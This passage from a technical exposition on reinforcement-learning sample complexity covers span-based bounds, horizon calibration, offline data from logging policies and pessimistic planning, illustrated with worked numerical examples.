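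This derivation gives a simple explanation of the exponent. Two factors of H come from squaring the range of the total reward, and the third comes from the number of samples needed to simulate one complete future. The proof assumes a bound only on the total discounted reward, whereas the other proofs assume a bound on each reward.

Simplicity has a price in the rest of the formula. The argument covers all Aˢ policies with a union bound, and it has to allow for worlds that use the same sample at two different steps, which give biased values. Ignoring logarithms of H and 1/ε, the number of samples per pair is

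(H³/ε²)·[log(1/ζ) + SAε].

The guarantee holds for every target loss without perturbed rewards. It matches the best possible rate, up to logarithms, as the failure probability ζ approaches zero with everything else fixed. With 10,000 state-action pairs and ε = 1, the extra term SAε is 10,000, so ζ would have to be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for log(1/ζ) to be as large. In a process of this size, SAε therefore dominates for any realistic failure probability.

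In very small processes, a theorem with an optimal rate can require more samples than another, because the constants matter more than the logarithms. With three states, two actions, H = 100, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the theorem by Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues requires about 1.7 billion samples per pair, while the one in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, whose rate is optimal, requires about 10 billion. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the requirements are about 3 trillion and 20 billion, respectively.

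### Constants, and what another method could gain

These figures are far larger than the sample sizes needed in the examples. A typical error of 1 in the loop took 62,000 samples, and the ten-action choice took about 160,000. The upper bound in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* contains the constant 37², or 1,369, multiplied by a logarithm that is about 15 for the larger process. For three states and two actions, the bound does not guarantee a loss below the maximum of 100 until n is about a million. In the three-state example, 500 samples were enough to make it very unlikely that the agent would miss a dangerous fall completely.

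The constants in the lower bound, by contrast, make it too low. For 1,000 states, ten actions, H = 100, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the bound implies only that every method needs at least about 145 samples per pair on average. The two theorems therefore place the worst-case requirement between 145 and 20 billion samples per pair. They establish how the requirement changes with the horizon and the target loss: doubling H multiplies it by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four. They are no use for deciding how many samples to collect for a particular problem.

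The growth rates still show that planning on an estimated model has no worst-case weakness of its own compared with other methods that fix their sample sizes in advance. If one of those methods needed only H² samples where the plug-in policy needed H³, its advantage would become arbitrarily large as γ approached one, but the lower bound rules this out. The bound also applies to methods that estimate action values without building a model. Variance-reduced Q-value iteration, which directly controls the sampling noise in its estimates, reached the H³ rate in 2018, two years before Agarwal and colleagues proved it for the plug-in policy beyond very small target losses. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee for variance-reduced Q-value iteration required at least H³ samples per pair.

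When the plug-in policy fails in these hardest cases, it fails because the samples contain too little information, as with the twenty samples in the three-state example, and every other method faces the same shortage. Other methods can still reduce the number of samples needed by a constant factor, but a larger reduction requires prior knowledge that rules out some of the hard processes.

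## When the discount horizon is the wrong measure of difficulty

With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by at most H. In the three-state example they differ by half of H when the horizon is long, but the courier's two states differ by only about 0.73, whether H is 10 or 10,000. The H³ growth in the required number of samples applies to processes in which mistakes have lasting effects. If the agent can recover from mistakes, far fewer samples may be enough, though not always for the plug-in policy.

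### Span, diameter and mixing time

The span of a set of values, which is the highest minus the lowest, can be small even if every value is large. Suppose a working machine earns 1 per step and at each step breaks down with probability 0.001. A broken machine earns nothing and at each step starts working again with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9999, a working machine is worth about 9,901, but a broken one is worth only 9.9 less, because the owner loses about ten steps of income.

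The diameter D is the longest average time needed to travel from one state to a different one, using the fastest policy for each pair. The span of the optimal values is at most D, because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one and then behave as if it had started there. The trip takes at most D steps on average, and the agent loses at most 1 unit of reward per step. The span can be much smaller than D if a state is hard to reach but worth little more than the others.

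The mixing time of a policy is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects where the agent is. Zurek and Chen require that, from every starting state, the absolute differences between the probability of being in each state and that state's long-run frequency add up to at most 1/2. The uniform mixing time τ is the longest mixing time of any deterministic policy. As γ approaches one, the span of the optimal values approaches a limit of at most 3τ.

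| Process, with H = 10,000 | Span of optimal values | Diameter | Uniform mixing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 0.73 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine | 9.9 | 1,000 | 13 |
| Three-state example | 5,000 | Infinite | Undefined |

### The span in place of one factor of H

A sample of 1,000 steps with a working machine contains no breakdowns about 37% of the time. The estimated value is then 10,000, which is 99 too high. If breakdowns were permanent, missing the same transition would make the estimate 9,091 too high.

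In *The Plug-in Approach*, Zurek and Chen turn this difference into a general guarantee. Let B be the span of the true optimal values, and B̂ the span of the plug-in policy's values in the estimated model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the planning loss is at most

H·√((B + B̂ + 1)/n).

The general bound √(H³/n) equals H·√(H/n), so the two spans replace one of its three factors of H.

The reason is easiest to see for γ very close to one. Measure every value from the lowest, so that each v(s) lies between 0 and B. By the Bellman equation, the average next value differs from v(s) by at most 1, since that difference is the gap between the current reward and the long-run average. The square of the average next value is therefore at least v(s)² − 2B. The variance of the next value is the average of v(s′)² minus that square, so it is at most

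average of v(s′)² − v(s)² + 2B.

Over a long run, the first two terms cancel from one step to the next, so the average variance is at most 2B. If the span B is 100, a single step can have a variance of 2,500, but the average cannot exceed 200. The typical one-step error is then at most about √(2B/n), and adding it up over H discounted visits gives a total of at most about H√(2B/n).

For a process with H = 10,000, B = 10 and a target loss of 100 (1% of H), the H³ rate requires about 100 million samples per state-action pair, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If B̂ is also 10, the span bound requires about 210,000.

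The agent can calculate B̂ but cannot assume it will be small. Zurek and Chen prove that B̂ is at most about four times B once n reaches roughly H²/B, provided the agent can get between any two states that it can keep revisiting. With fewer samples, the estimated model can have a much larger span than the true process. In this case H²/B is 10 million, far more than 210,000.

### A two-state process in which the plug-in policy fails

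Zurek and Chen give an example of this. It has two states, called "bonus" and "steady" here, with two actions in each. The probabilities and one reward depend on the number of samples, n.

| State | Action | Reward | True transition | Transition in the misleading sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Work | 1/2 + 1/n | To steady with probability 1/n, otherwise stay | Always stay |
| Bonus | Idle | 0 | To steady with probability 1/n, otherwise stay | Same as the true one |
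| Steady | Remain | 1/2 | Always stay | Same as the true one |
| Steady | Search | 0 | To bonus with probability 1/n, otherwise stay | Same as the true one |

The best policy works in the bonus state and remains in the steady state. A visit to the bonus state lasts n steps on average and gives an extra reward of 1/n at each step, so the total advantage, and therefore the limiting span, is 1. The diameter is n, because getting from either state to the other takes n steps on average.

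Let n be 100 and H be n², or 10,000. With probability 0.37, none of the 100 samples of working in the bonus state shows a move to the steady state. In that case, the bonus state pays 0.51 per step forever in the estimated model. Searching for it loses about 50 in income, but the extra 0.01 per step seems to be worth up to 100 over the horizon. The plug-in policy therefore searches whenever it is in the steady state, where the estimated value is 5,049.5 for searching and 5,000 for remaining.

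In the true process, the agent searches for 100 steps on average and works in the bonus state for another 100, then falls back and starts searching again. It earns nothing about half the time. The policy's true value from the steady state is 2,537, so the planning loss is 2,463, almost a quarter of H.

The table shows the sample that Zurek and Chen analyse, in which the other three estimates are exactly right. They prove that, for any n above ten, such a sample has a probability of at least 1/25 and leads to a loss of at least H/5. More generally, the plug-in policy makes the same mistake whenever no sample of working shows an exit and at least one sample of searching shows a success. For n = 100, that happens about 23% of the time.

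### The same data with the span known

An agent that knows the span can avoid this mistake by planning with a smaller discount factor. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, bound the resulting loss in average reward per step by three terms. If h is the planner's effective horizon, the terms are

B/h + √((B + 1)/n) + h/n,

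up to constants and logarithms, where B is now the limiting span. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and the last allows for an estimated span that grows with the planner's horizon. Setting h to about √(n(B + 1)) keeps both of them no larger than the middle term, which does not depend on h.

In the two-state example, this rule gives h = √200, or about 14. Over 14 steps, the bonus state can add at most 0.14 in reward, while a single step of searching loses 0.5. The agent therefore stays in the steady state for every sample, including the misleading one. This policy is also optimal for the original horizon of 10,000. With the misleading sample, the planner starts to search only when its horizon exceeds about n²/2, or 5,000.

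The data were good enough for a good decision even without knowledge of the span. The agent could not rule out that the bonus state lasts forever, because the misleading sample would be more likely in that case than in the true process. But remaining in the steady state loses only 49.5 if the bonus is permanent, while searching loses 2,463 if it is temporary. An agent that always remains loses less than 50 in either case. In the three-state example, the safe choice and the risky choice could each lose more than 30, so no rule could do well in both cases. The plug-in policy's loss here is therefore a fault of the method, which compares estimated values and ignores how much the agent would lose if those estimates were wrong.

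This does not contradict the worst-case results for the plug-in policy, which cover all processes with a given H. With 100 samples and a horizon of 10,000, no method can guarantee anything useful for every process with that horizon, but methods that use the span can still give a guarantee for those with a small span.

### The average-reward limit

As γ approaches one, the goal becomes maximizing the average reward per step. Dividing the planning loss by H gives the loss per step, c, and the span bound becomes √((B + B̂ + 1)/n), which does not depend on H. If B̂ is about the same as B, roughly B/c² samples per state-action pair are enough for a loss of c per step.

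The limit creates a new difficulty when the estimated model splits into parts with no route between them, which can happen even if the agent can travel between all the states of the true process. With n = 100 in the two-state example, about 5% of samples contain no moves between the states. In a model estimated from such a sample, the bonus state gives a reward of 0.51 per step forever and the steady state gives 0.50. The difference between their total rewards grows without limit, so B̂ is infinite and the bound is useless. Value iteration, which computes values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, may also fail to converge in finite time when the future is undiscounted.

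Zurek and Chen repair the estimated model by anchoring it. They choose any state s₀ and change the estimated transitions so that at every step, whatever the action, the agent jumps to s₀ with probability 1/n and otherwise moves as before. Every state now leads to s₀, so the model cannot split into disconnected parts. The change is of order 1/n, which is small compared with a sampling error of order 1/√n.

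Anchoring is closely related to discounting. For undiscounted rewards, the Bellman equation of the anchored model is

g + v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + (1 − 1/n) Σ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s₀)/n ]

where g is the optimal average reward and v gives the relative values of the states. Only differences in v matter, so v(s₀) can be set to zero. What remains is a discounted Bellman equation with γ = 1 − 1/n and the constant g subtracted from every reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which actions are best. Planning on the anchored model is therefore equivalent to discounted planning with an effective horizon of n, and the choice of s₀ makes no difference to the plan.

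In the two-state example, this horizon is 100, well below 5,000, so the anchored planner also stays in the steady state. But in general, the guarantee depends on the span of the anchored model, which the true span does not necessarily bound.

Once n exceeds the diameter D by a logarithmic factor, the diameter of the estimated model is at most 14D with high probability. The anchored method then needs about D/c² samples per state-action pair, and the agent doesn't have to know D. Zurek and Chen obtain the corresponding rate τ/c² by also adding tiny random amounts to the rewards.

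In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen prove that the plain average-reward method reaches the D/c² rate without anchoring. Their lower bound for methods that fix their sample sizes in advance matches this rate up to a constant. The two-state example is consistent with the guarantee because its diameter is n, so a bound of order √(D/n) allows a loss of 1 per step, which is the most any policy can lose.

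### Reaching the span rate without knowing the span

Real agents rarely know the span, and they cannot generally estimate it first. In the two-state example, the limiting span is 1 if the bonus lasts 100 steps on average and 51 if it lasts forever, and a hundred samples are often too few to distinguish these cases. Zurek and Chen report that no method can always estimate the span to within a constant factor using a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the span.

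Planning with a horizon of about √n avoids the need to know B. The estimated span then stays under control, but the B/h term becomes B/√n, so the method needs about B²/c² samples. Zurek and Chen closed this gap in February 2025 with a procedure called horizon calibration. It tries horizons between √n and n, doubling each time, and finds a near-optimal policy of the estimated model for each. Each policy then gets a score:

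(1−γ)·(lowest estimated value) − α√((estimated span + 1)/n),

where α is a known factor that grows slowly with n, and some smaller terms are left out. With high probability, the score is a lower limit on the average reward that the policy really earns. The procedure returns the policy with the highest score.

The misleading two-state sample shows the penalty's effect. With α set to 1 for illustration, the policy that remains in the steady state scores 0.37 at a horizon of 64. The policy that searches, computed at a horizon of 10,000, has a slightly higher estimated reward per step (0.505 instead of 0.5), but its estimated span of 50.5 lowers its score to −0.21. The procedure would not try a horizon this long with only 100 samples, but it would reject the policy even if it did.

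Horizon calibration achieves the B/c² rate, up to logarithmic factors, using the same estimated model that produced a bad plug-in policy. A second version takes a target loss instead of a fixed sample. It doubles the sample size until upper and lower bounds on the average reward are close enough, so it also certifies how good the policy is.

| Planning method | Samples per pair for a loss of c per step | Must know |
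|---|---|---|
| Average reward, no changes | D/c² | Nothing |
| Anchoring and perturbed rewards | min(D, τ)/c² | Nothing |
| Discounting, horizon set from the span | (B + 1)/c² | B |
| Discounting, horizon about √n | (B² + 1)/c² | Nothing |
| Horizon calibration | (B + 1)/c² | Nothing |

These rates leave out constants and logarithms, which are large for horizon calibration. With two states, two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the published formula for α keeps every score below zero until n is about 20 million. Zurek and Chen did not try to make α small, and expect a smaller one to work.

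Another method penalizes the span directly during planning. It can do better than the B/c² rate when a simple policy is nearly as good as the best one. For example, if the optimal policy depends on a state that takes a very long time to reach, the agent can use a slightly worse policy that ignores that state.

Not knowing the span hurts an agent more when it has to learn while acting. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that any such agent without this knowledge incurs initial regret of order B²SA. It has to explore for longer because it can't rule out a distant state that is very valuable.

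### Counting episodes instead of transitions

Another group of results removes almost all dependence on the horizon for tasks with a fixed length, T, and the same transition probabilities at every step. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, and it may all arrive in a single step. The sample size is the number of episodes.

In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the required number of episodes must grow at least as some power of T. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with a method for which the number of episodes grows only as a power of log T. The method builds a finite list of policies that must include a near-optimal one for any process. It then evaluates every policy on the list, reusing recorded transitions to piece together new trajectories. The list grows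 exponentially with the number of states and actions, so the method is impractical. Wang and colleagues did not use an estimated model because they could not prove a logarithmic bound for one.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for the plug-in policy itself. Let K be the number of episodes, and let d be the smallest share of the recorded transitions that any state-action pair has. Ignoring logarithms, including those of T, the planning loss is at most

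√(1/(Kd)) + S/(Kd).

If the data cover all pairs equally, d is 1/(SA), and the first term requires about SA/ε² episodes. No method can improve on that term by more than logarithmic factors.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (July 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues removed even the logarithm of T from the bound for an agent that explores as it learns. Its total loss over K episodes is at most about √(SAK) + S⁸A³. The first term matches the best possible rate for one-step problems, but the second is 800 million with only ten states and two actions. Since an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, the bound is then informative only after more than 800 million episodes.

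These results are consistent with the H³ rate for discounted processes because the units are different. Limiting the total reward to 1 means measuring the loss as a fraction c of the maximum, which reduces the H³ rate to H/c² samples per pair. An episode of length H contains H transitions, so H/c² transitions amount to 1/c² episodes. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, a factor of H likewise remains for discounted processes with total reward at most 1, where the sample size is the number of transitions.

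The rescaled results show that errors do not compound further over long sequences of decisions once loss is measured as a fraction of the maximum and data is counted in episodes, but not that a fixed set of transitions remains adequate as the horizon grows. With H = 10,000 and a loss of 1% of the maximum, each state-action pair still requires 100 million transitions, or 10,000 episodes' worth. A small span, by contrast, reduces the number of transitions required.

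Longer episodes help only if the extra steps provide useful data. In the three-state example with q = 0.05, an agent that always takes the risky action falls after 20 steps on average and spends the rest of the episode in the third state. An episode of 10,000 steps therefore provides about as many samples of the risky action as one of 1,000. The share d is roughly 20/T, so the first term of the bound becomes about √(T/(20K)), and the number of episodes needed again grows in proportion to their length.

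## Data collected by following a policy, and pessimistic planning

With a generative model, an agent that knows too little about an action can sample it again. Most real records don't allow this, because they cover only the states reached and the actions taken under the logging policy, the policy that someone followed while recording the data. Sometimes, someone must choose that policy before seeing any data, as in healthcare, where experimenting on patients may be too dangerous. *The Curse of Working with Policy-induced Data in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of episodes needed to find a good policy can then grow exponentially with the horizon, unless the process has few states.

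### A chain with the answer at the end

Their hard case is a chain of T states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and every other action ends the episode with no reward. In the last state, the forward action gives a random reward with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 2ε or −2ε. The best policy completes the chain and earns 2ε on average if the mean is positive, and stops early and earns 0 if it is negative. Only episodes that take the forward action in all T states give evidence about the sign of the mean.

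With four actions and ten steps, a policy that picks actions uniformly at random completes the chain with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about once in a million episodes. If ε is 0.1, the mean reward is 0.2 or −0.2, and an agent needs about 68 observations of the reward to get the sign of the mean right 95% of the time. The uniform policy takes about 71 million episodes to produce that many observations.

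The same problem is easy when the learner can choose what data to collect. With a generative model, 68 samples of each of the 44 state-action pairs would be enough, or about 3,000 in total. An agent that could adjust its behaviour as it learned would need fewer than 100 episodes. It would take at most 30 to find the ten correct actions by elimination, and then 68 complete runs.

A different logging policy would not help. The proof constructs the chain after someone has chosen the logging policy, and the correct action in each state is the one that this policy takes least often. Its probability is at most 1/A, so the policy completes the chain with probability at most 1/Aᵀ. For tasks of fixed length T, the number of episodes that any method needs is therefore at least of order

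A^min(S−1,T)/ε².

The original version of the paper, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), includes the constants. With a 5% chance of failure, the bound for the ten-step chain is 21 million episodes, within a factor of four of the 71 million above. The argument also works if the unknown reward is replaced by a random transition with an unknown probability.

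The exponent is the smaller of S−1 and T because the chain needs a separate state for each step, plus one for the dead end. So a long task with only a few states is still manageable.

In a discounted process, the exponent depends on how many steps it takes for the discounted value of a reward of 1 to fall to 2ε. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and enough states, the bound is on the order of 4¹⁶ (about 4 billion) episodes for γ = 0.9 and 4¹⁶¹ (about 10⁹⁷) for γ = 0.99. With a generative model, the same change in γ multiplies the worst-case requirement by about a thousand.

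For average reward, no finite amount of data is enough for every problem. Suppose the end of the chain leads to the rewarding state with probability p, and otherwise back to the start. A policy that keeps trying eventually reaches the rewarding state, so p has no effect on its average reward. But the amount of data needed grows as 1/p, and p can be arbitrarily small.

### A nearly matching guarantee and its correction

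Xiao and colleagues also proved that the plug-in policy comes close to this limit in discounted processes. Ignoring logarithms, its loss is at most about 4ε after

S³·A^(min(T,S)+2)·H⁴/ε²

episodes, where T is now the length of the recorded episodes, which must be long enough for later rewards not to matter. This loss is an average over a fixed distribution of starting states. The largest loss over all states would be a hopeless target, because no logging policy can provide data on a state that no policy reaches.

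The guarantee applies when the agent draws one of the Aˢ deterministic policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. By step t, a deterministic policy has made choices in at most min(t,S) different states, so a randomly drawn policy matches all of those choices with probability at least 1/A^min(t,S). The data therefore include some experience of what the optimal policy would do.

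The original version made this claim for the uniform policy, which picks an action uniformly at random at every step. Its proof treated following this policy as equivalent to following a deterministic policy drawn at random, but the revised version gives a two-state counterexample. One action keeps the agent in the first state, and the other makes it leave for good. The uniform policy stays ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, while a randomly drawn deterministic policy does so with probability 1/2, because it makes the same choice every time.

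Xiao and colleagues leave open whether the uniform policy has a similar guarantee, but the RL Theory lecture notes still state the original claim. The lower bound still holds after the correction, and the revised proof extends it to logging policies drawn at random for each episode. In the chain, the two ways of collecting data work equally well because the agent never makes a choice in the same state twice.

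### Data from a nearly optimal policy

Records from an already good policy may not avoid the problem. A policy that quits the chain at the first step earns 0, and the best policy earns at most 0.2, so the quitting policy is within 0.2 of optimal whether or not advancing is better than quitting. Its records contain no complete runs, so they may contain nothing about how to improve on it. Xiao and colleagues prove in general that halving the loss of such a policy can still take an exponential number of episodes.

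Data from a policy that usually takes the same actions as the optimal one are much more useful. If advancing is optimal and the logging policy takes the correct action 90% of the time in each state, it completes 35% of its episodes, so collecting the 68 observations takes only about 195 episodes. The data are more useful because they cover the states and actions of the optimal policy. A logging policy can have a high value without providing this coverage.

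### Actions with little or no data

When the data contain no examples of an action in some state, the planner can treat all next states as equally likely. Xiao and colleagues instead set all the next-state probabilities to zero, which gives the future after an untried action a value of zero.

This choice can determine what the plug-in policy does. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a process has ten states. In nine of them the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, so each is worth 50. In the tenth, an action that has already been tried gives a reward of 0.3 and keeps the agent there, so repeating it forever is worth 30. An untried action in the same state gives no immediate reward.

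With equal probabilities, the untried action appears to have a 90% chance of leading to a better state, so it seems worth 49.4 and the plug-in policy takes it. With zero probabilities, it seems worth 0, so the policy stays with the familiar action. If the untried action leaves the agent where it is, the first policy earns nothing forever and loses 30. If it leads to one of the better states, the second policy loses 19.5. The data give no reason to prefer either convention.

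Xiao and colleagues note that the convention changes only a constant factor in their guarantee for the plug-in policy. With as many episodes as that guarantee requires, the data almost certainly include every state-action pair that matters, but real datasets are often far smaller.

Having one observation of an action can be as misleading as having none. Suppose a start state offers a familiar action with 10,000 observations and fifty unusual actions with one observation each. No action gives an immediate reward. The familiar action leads to a state worth 80. Each unusual action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state worth 0.

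There is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the fifty observations was a lucky success. In the estimated model, the action that produced it always succeeds and is worth 99, so the plug-in policy takes it. Its true value is 9.9, while the familiar action is worth 79.2, so the planning loss is 69.3. A million more observations of the familiar action would not change this. Jamieson calls this kind of failure "the exploitation trap" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

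### Planning on a low estimate of value

Pessimistic planning avoids the trap by lowering the estimated value of an action according to how little data there is on it. In Jamieson's version for tasks of fixed length T, the planner takes these steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs at each step of the task, and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts as usual.
2. Give each pair a penalty b = T√(L/(2N)), where N is its count and L is the logarithm of 8SAT/ζ. This is the largest error that Hoeffding's inequality allows in the average value of the next state, except with a small probability.
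3. Start at the last step and work backwards. Score each action by adding its reward to the estimated average of the low values of the next states, then subtracting b.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest score, and use that score as the low value of the state.

Pessimistic planning differs from ordinary planning only in that it subtracts b. Because b is proportional to 1/√N, an action observed once has a penalty 100 times as large as an action observed 10,000 times.

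In the example with fifty unusual actions, suppose the agent already knows the values of the destination states, so that only the first step needs a penalty. With H = 100 in place of T, and L set to 10 for illustration, the penalty is 2.2 for the familiar action and 224 for each unusual one. The familiar action scores 77.0 and even the unusual action with the luckiest data scores −125, so the pessimistic planner correctly chooses the familiar action.

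### Why only the optimal policy's coverage matters

Jamieson proves a bound on the loss of each method. Both apply with probability at least 1−ζ:

plug-in loss ≤ 2 Σ (visits by π⋆ + visits by π̂) × b

pessimistic loss ≤ 2 Σ (visits by π⋆) × b

The sums run over all steps and state-action pairs, and "visits" means the probability that the policy is at that pair at that step. The proof simplifies real records by assuming that the samples are independent, the counts are fixed and every pair is observed at least once.

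One part of the plug-in bound limits the evaluation error of the optimal policy π⋆, and the other limits that of π̂. Good data on π⋆ reduce the first error but not the second, because π̂ may lead to states and actions with hardly any data.

With pessimism, the chosen policy earns at least as much as the planner predicts, provided every penalty is at least as large as the sampling error it is meant to cover. At the last step, no low value is then above what the chosen policy really earns. One step earlier, the estimated average of the next low values may be too high, but by no more than b, which the planner has subtracted. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

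The loss is therefore at most the difference between the optimal value and the low value. In each state, the planner's chosen action scores at least as high as the optimal action. The penalty can make the optimal action's score too low by b, and sampling error can lower it by another b. Adding these amounts along the path of the optimal policy gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

In the example with fifty unusual actions, the optimal policy takes only the familiar action, so the pessimistic bound is about 4.5, and it would be the same with a thousand unusual actions. The plug-in bound also includes twice the penalty of 224 for the unusual action that the plug-in policy takes, so it doesn't rule out any loss possible in this process.

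### How much data a given coverage requires

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a number, C⋆. For each state-action pair, they divide its share of the optimal policy's discounted visits by its share of the data. C⋆ is the largest of these ratios.

If the optimal policy produced the data, C⋆ is 1. If the optimal policy makes 10% of its visits to a pair that accounts for 0.1% of the data, C⋆ is at least 100. Actions that the optimal policy never takes do not affect C⋆, even if they are missing from the data.

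Rashidinejad and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of samples pessimistic planning needs in discounted processes, and a lower bound for any method. *Settling the Sample Complexity* later closed most of the gap between the two bounds. The table gives the total number of samples needed for a loss of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Total samples | With S = 1,000, C⋆ = 2, H = 100 and ε = 1 |
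|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues, pessimistic planning | SC⋆H⁵/ε² | 20 trillion |
| *Settling the Sample Complexity*, pessimistic planning | SC⋆H³/ε² | 2 billion |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues, lower bound for any method | S(C⋆−1)H³/ε² | 1 billion |

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gets its improvement by using a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's. The result also holds with a slightly smaller version of C⋆. For tasks of fixed length whose transition probabilities change from step to step, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a requirement of SC⋆T³/ε² episodes, again ignoring logarithms. It also cautions that a single worst-case ratio hides differences between problems.

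The amount of data needed grows as H³, as it does with a generative model, but C⋆ replaces the number of actions, A. If the optimal policy visits all states equally often and the data contain all state-action pairs equally often, C⋆ equals A, and the formula becomes the generative-model rate SAH³/ε². If most of the data come from the optimal policy, C⋆ is close to 1, and the number of actions hardly affects how much data is needed.

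Rashidinejad and colleagues show that with purely expert data, the loss shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the total number of samples. Ten times as much data cuts the bound on the loss to a tenth, instead of about a third.

None of these results guarantees that C⋆ is small. In the ten-step chain with a uniform logging policy, the optimal policy is about a million times as likely as the logging policy to take the last correct action. Xiao and colleagues object that bounds based on coverage don't help in choosing a logging policy. They also prove a guarantee for pessimistic planning similar to the one for the plug-in policy, and do not expect pessimism to do much better in the worst case.

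### The cost of caution

In the three-state example with γ = 0.99, the plug-in policy took the risky action after twenty samples without a fall, and lost 33.2 if the true probability of a fall, q, was 0.05. A pessimist could instead use the highest q that is consistent with the sample at 95% confidence. This is the value for which twenty samples without a fall have a probability of 0.05:

(1−q)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives q = 0.14.

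With q at 0.14, the risky action is worth 6.8, so the pessimistic planner chooses the safe action, worth 50, and avoids the loss. But if q is really 0, the risky action is worth 100 and the planner gives up 50. It switches to the risky action only when it has enough samples with no falls to bring the limit on q below the break-even point of 0.0101. This takes 296 samples, or about three times the horizon.

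The table compares the average losses of the two methods with twenty samples. The pessimistic method always chooses the safe action, even when the samples contain no falls.

| True q | Better action | Average plug-in loss | Average pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky | 0 | 50.0 |
| 0.001 | Risky | 0.8 | 41.0 |
| 0.005 | Risky | 1.6 | 16.9 |
| 0.033 | Safe | 13.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Safe | 11.9 | 0 |

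The plug-in policy's average loss is at most 13.6 for every q, while the pessimistic policy's can reach 50. This is consistent with the guarantee for pessimistic planning, because when q is 0 the optimal policy takes the risky action at every step, and twenty samples are poor coverage of an action repeated so often.

A general-purpose penalty can be much more cautious than this limit on q. Suppose the agent subtracts b = H√(L/(2N)) at every step, with L = ln 20. If the sample contains no falls, the risky action's pessimistic value is 100 − 100b. This value exceeds 50 only if b is below 0.5, which takes about 60,000 samples without a fall instead of 296. The required number grows with H² instead of H. With a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, it grows with H again, because the estimated variance is zero when every sample has the same outcome.

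Caution loses much less reward in the two-state process with a temporary bonus, where staying in the steady state never loses more than 50. If 100 samples of working in the bonus state include no exit, the exit probability could still be as high as 0.03 at 95% confidence. The bonus might then last only 34 steps and add 0.34 in total, far less than the reward lost by searching for it, so a pessimistic planner stays in the steady state.

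If the logging policy usually chose the best action, it may be even simpler to choose the action that appears most often in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in problems with a single state, the error of this method shrinks exponentially with N when the logging policy chooses the best action more than half the time. For example, if it chooses the best action 80% of the time, that action is in the majority in 99.7% of samples of size twenty. Pessimistic planning cannot match this rate unless the user knows beforehand that the logging policy favors the best action this strongly.

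*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), another paper led by Xiao, raises a more general doubt about pessimism. It considers problems with a single state and a fixed number of observations of each action. The agent adjusts each action's average observed reward by an amount that depends on that number, then picks the action with the highest result. A pessimistic agent adjusts the averages downwards, an optimistic one adjusts them upwards, and the plug-in method leaves them unchanged. With suitably sized adjustments for the first two, all three methods have the smallest possible worst-case loss, up to a factor of order √log(kn), where k is the number of actions and n is the total number of observations.

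The pessimistic and optimistic rules each have their own worst case. Suppose one action has 10,000 observations and another has 25, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the second average is 0.2, so the data may not show whether the second action is 0.2 better or 0.2 worse than the first. The pessimistic rule avoids the second action and loses 0.2 if it is better, while the optimistic rule chooses it and loses 0.2 if it is worse. The two mistakes count equally under worst-case loss, so the paper concludes that choosing between the rules requires a finer criterion.

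C⋆ provides one such criterion, with stronger guarantees when the data cover the optimal policy well. This favours pessimism if whoever collected the data usually acted well. Xiao and colleagues say that most of the promising results on learning from fixed data rely on datasets collected by noisy versions of nearly optimal policies, which they consider unrealistic. If whoever collected the data avoided a good action out of habit, a pessimistic planner would avoid it too.

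## Planning with a shorter horizon than the one that counts

Pessimistic planning restrains the planner most where data are scarce. A cruder but common restraint is to plan with a guidance discount factor below the true γ, which gives less weight to the distant future everywhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in mobile health, medicine and education, some of which plan with a discount factor of zero.

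One reason to plan with a discount factor smaller than γ, called the guidance discount factor, is to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues gave another in 2015. When the model is estimated from a small sample, a policy computed with the smaller discount factor can get a higher return in the true process, even when that return is measured with γ. Below, h is the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − guidance discount factor), and H is still 1/(1−γ).

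### Counting the policies that could be optimal

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. A very flexible curve fitted to a few points follows the noise, and a simpler curve often predicts better. Similarly, a planner that searches many policies can choose one that fits the noise in the data. Their theorem shows that a smaller guidance factor leaves a smaller set of policies to search.

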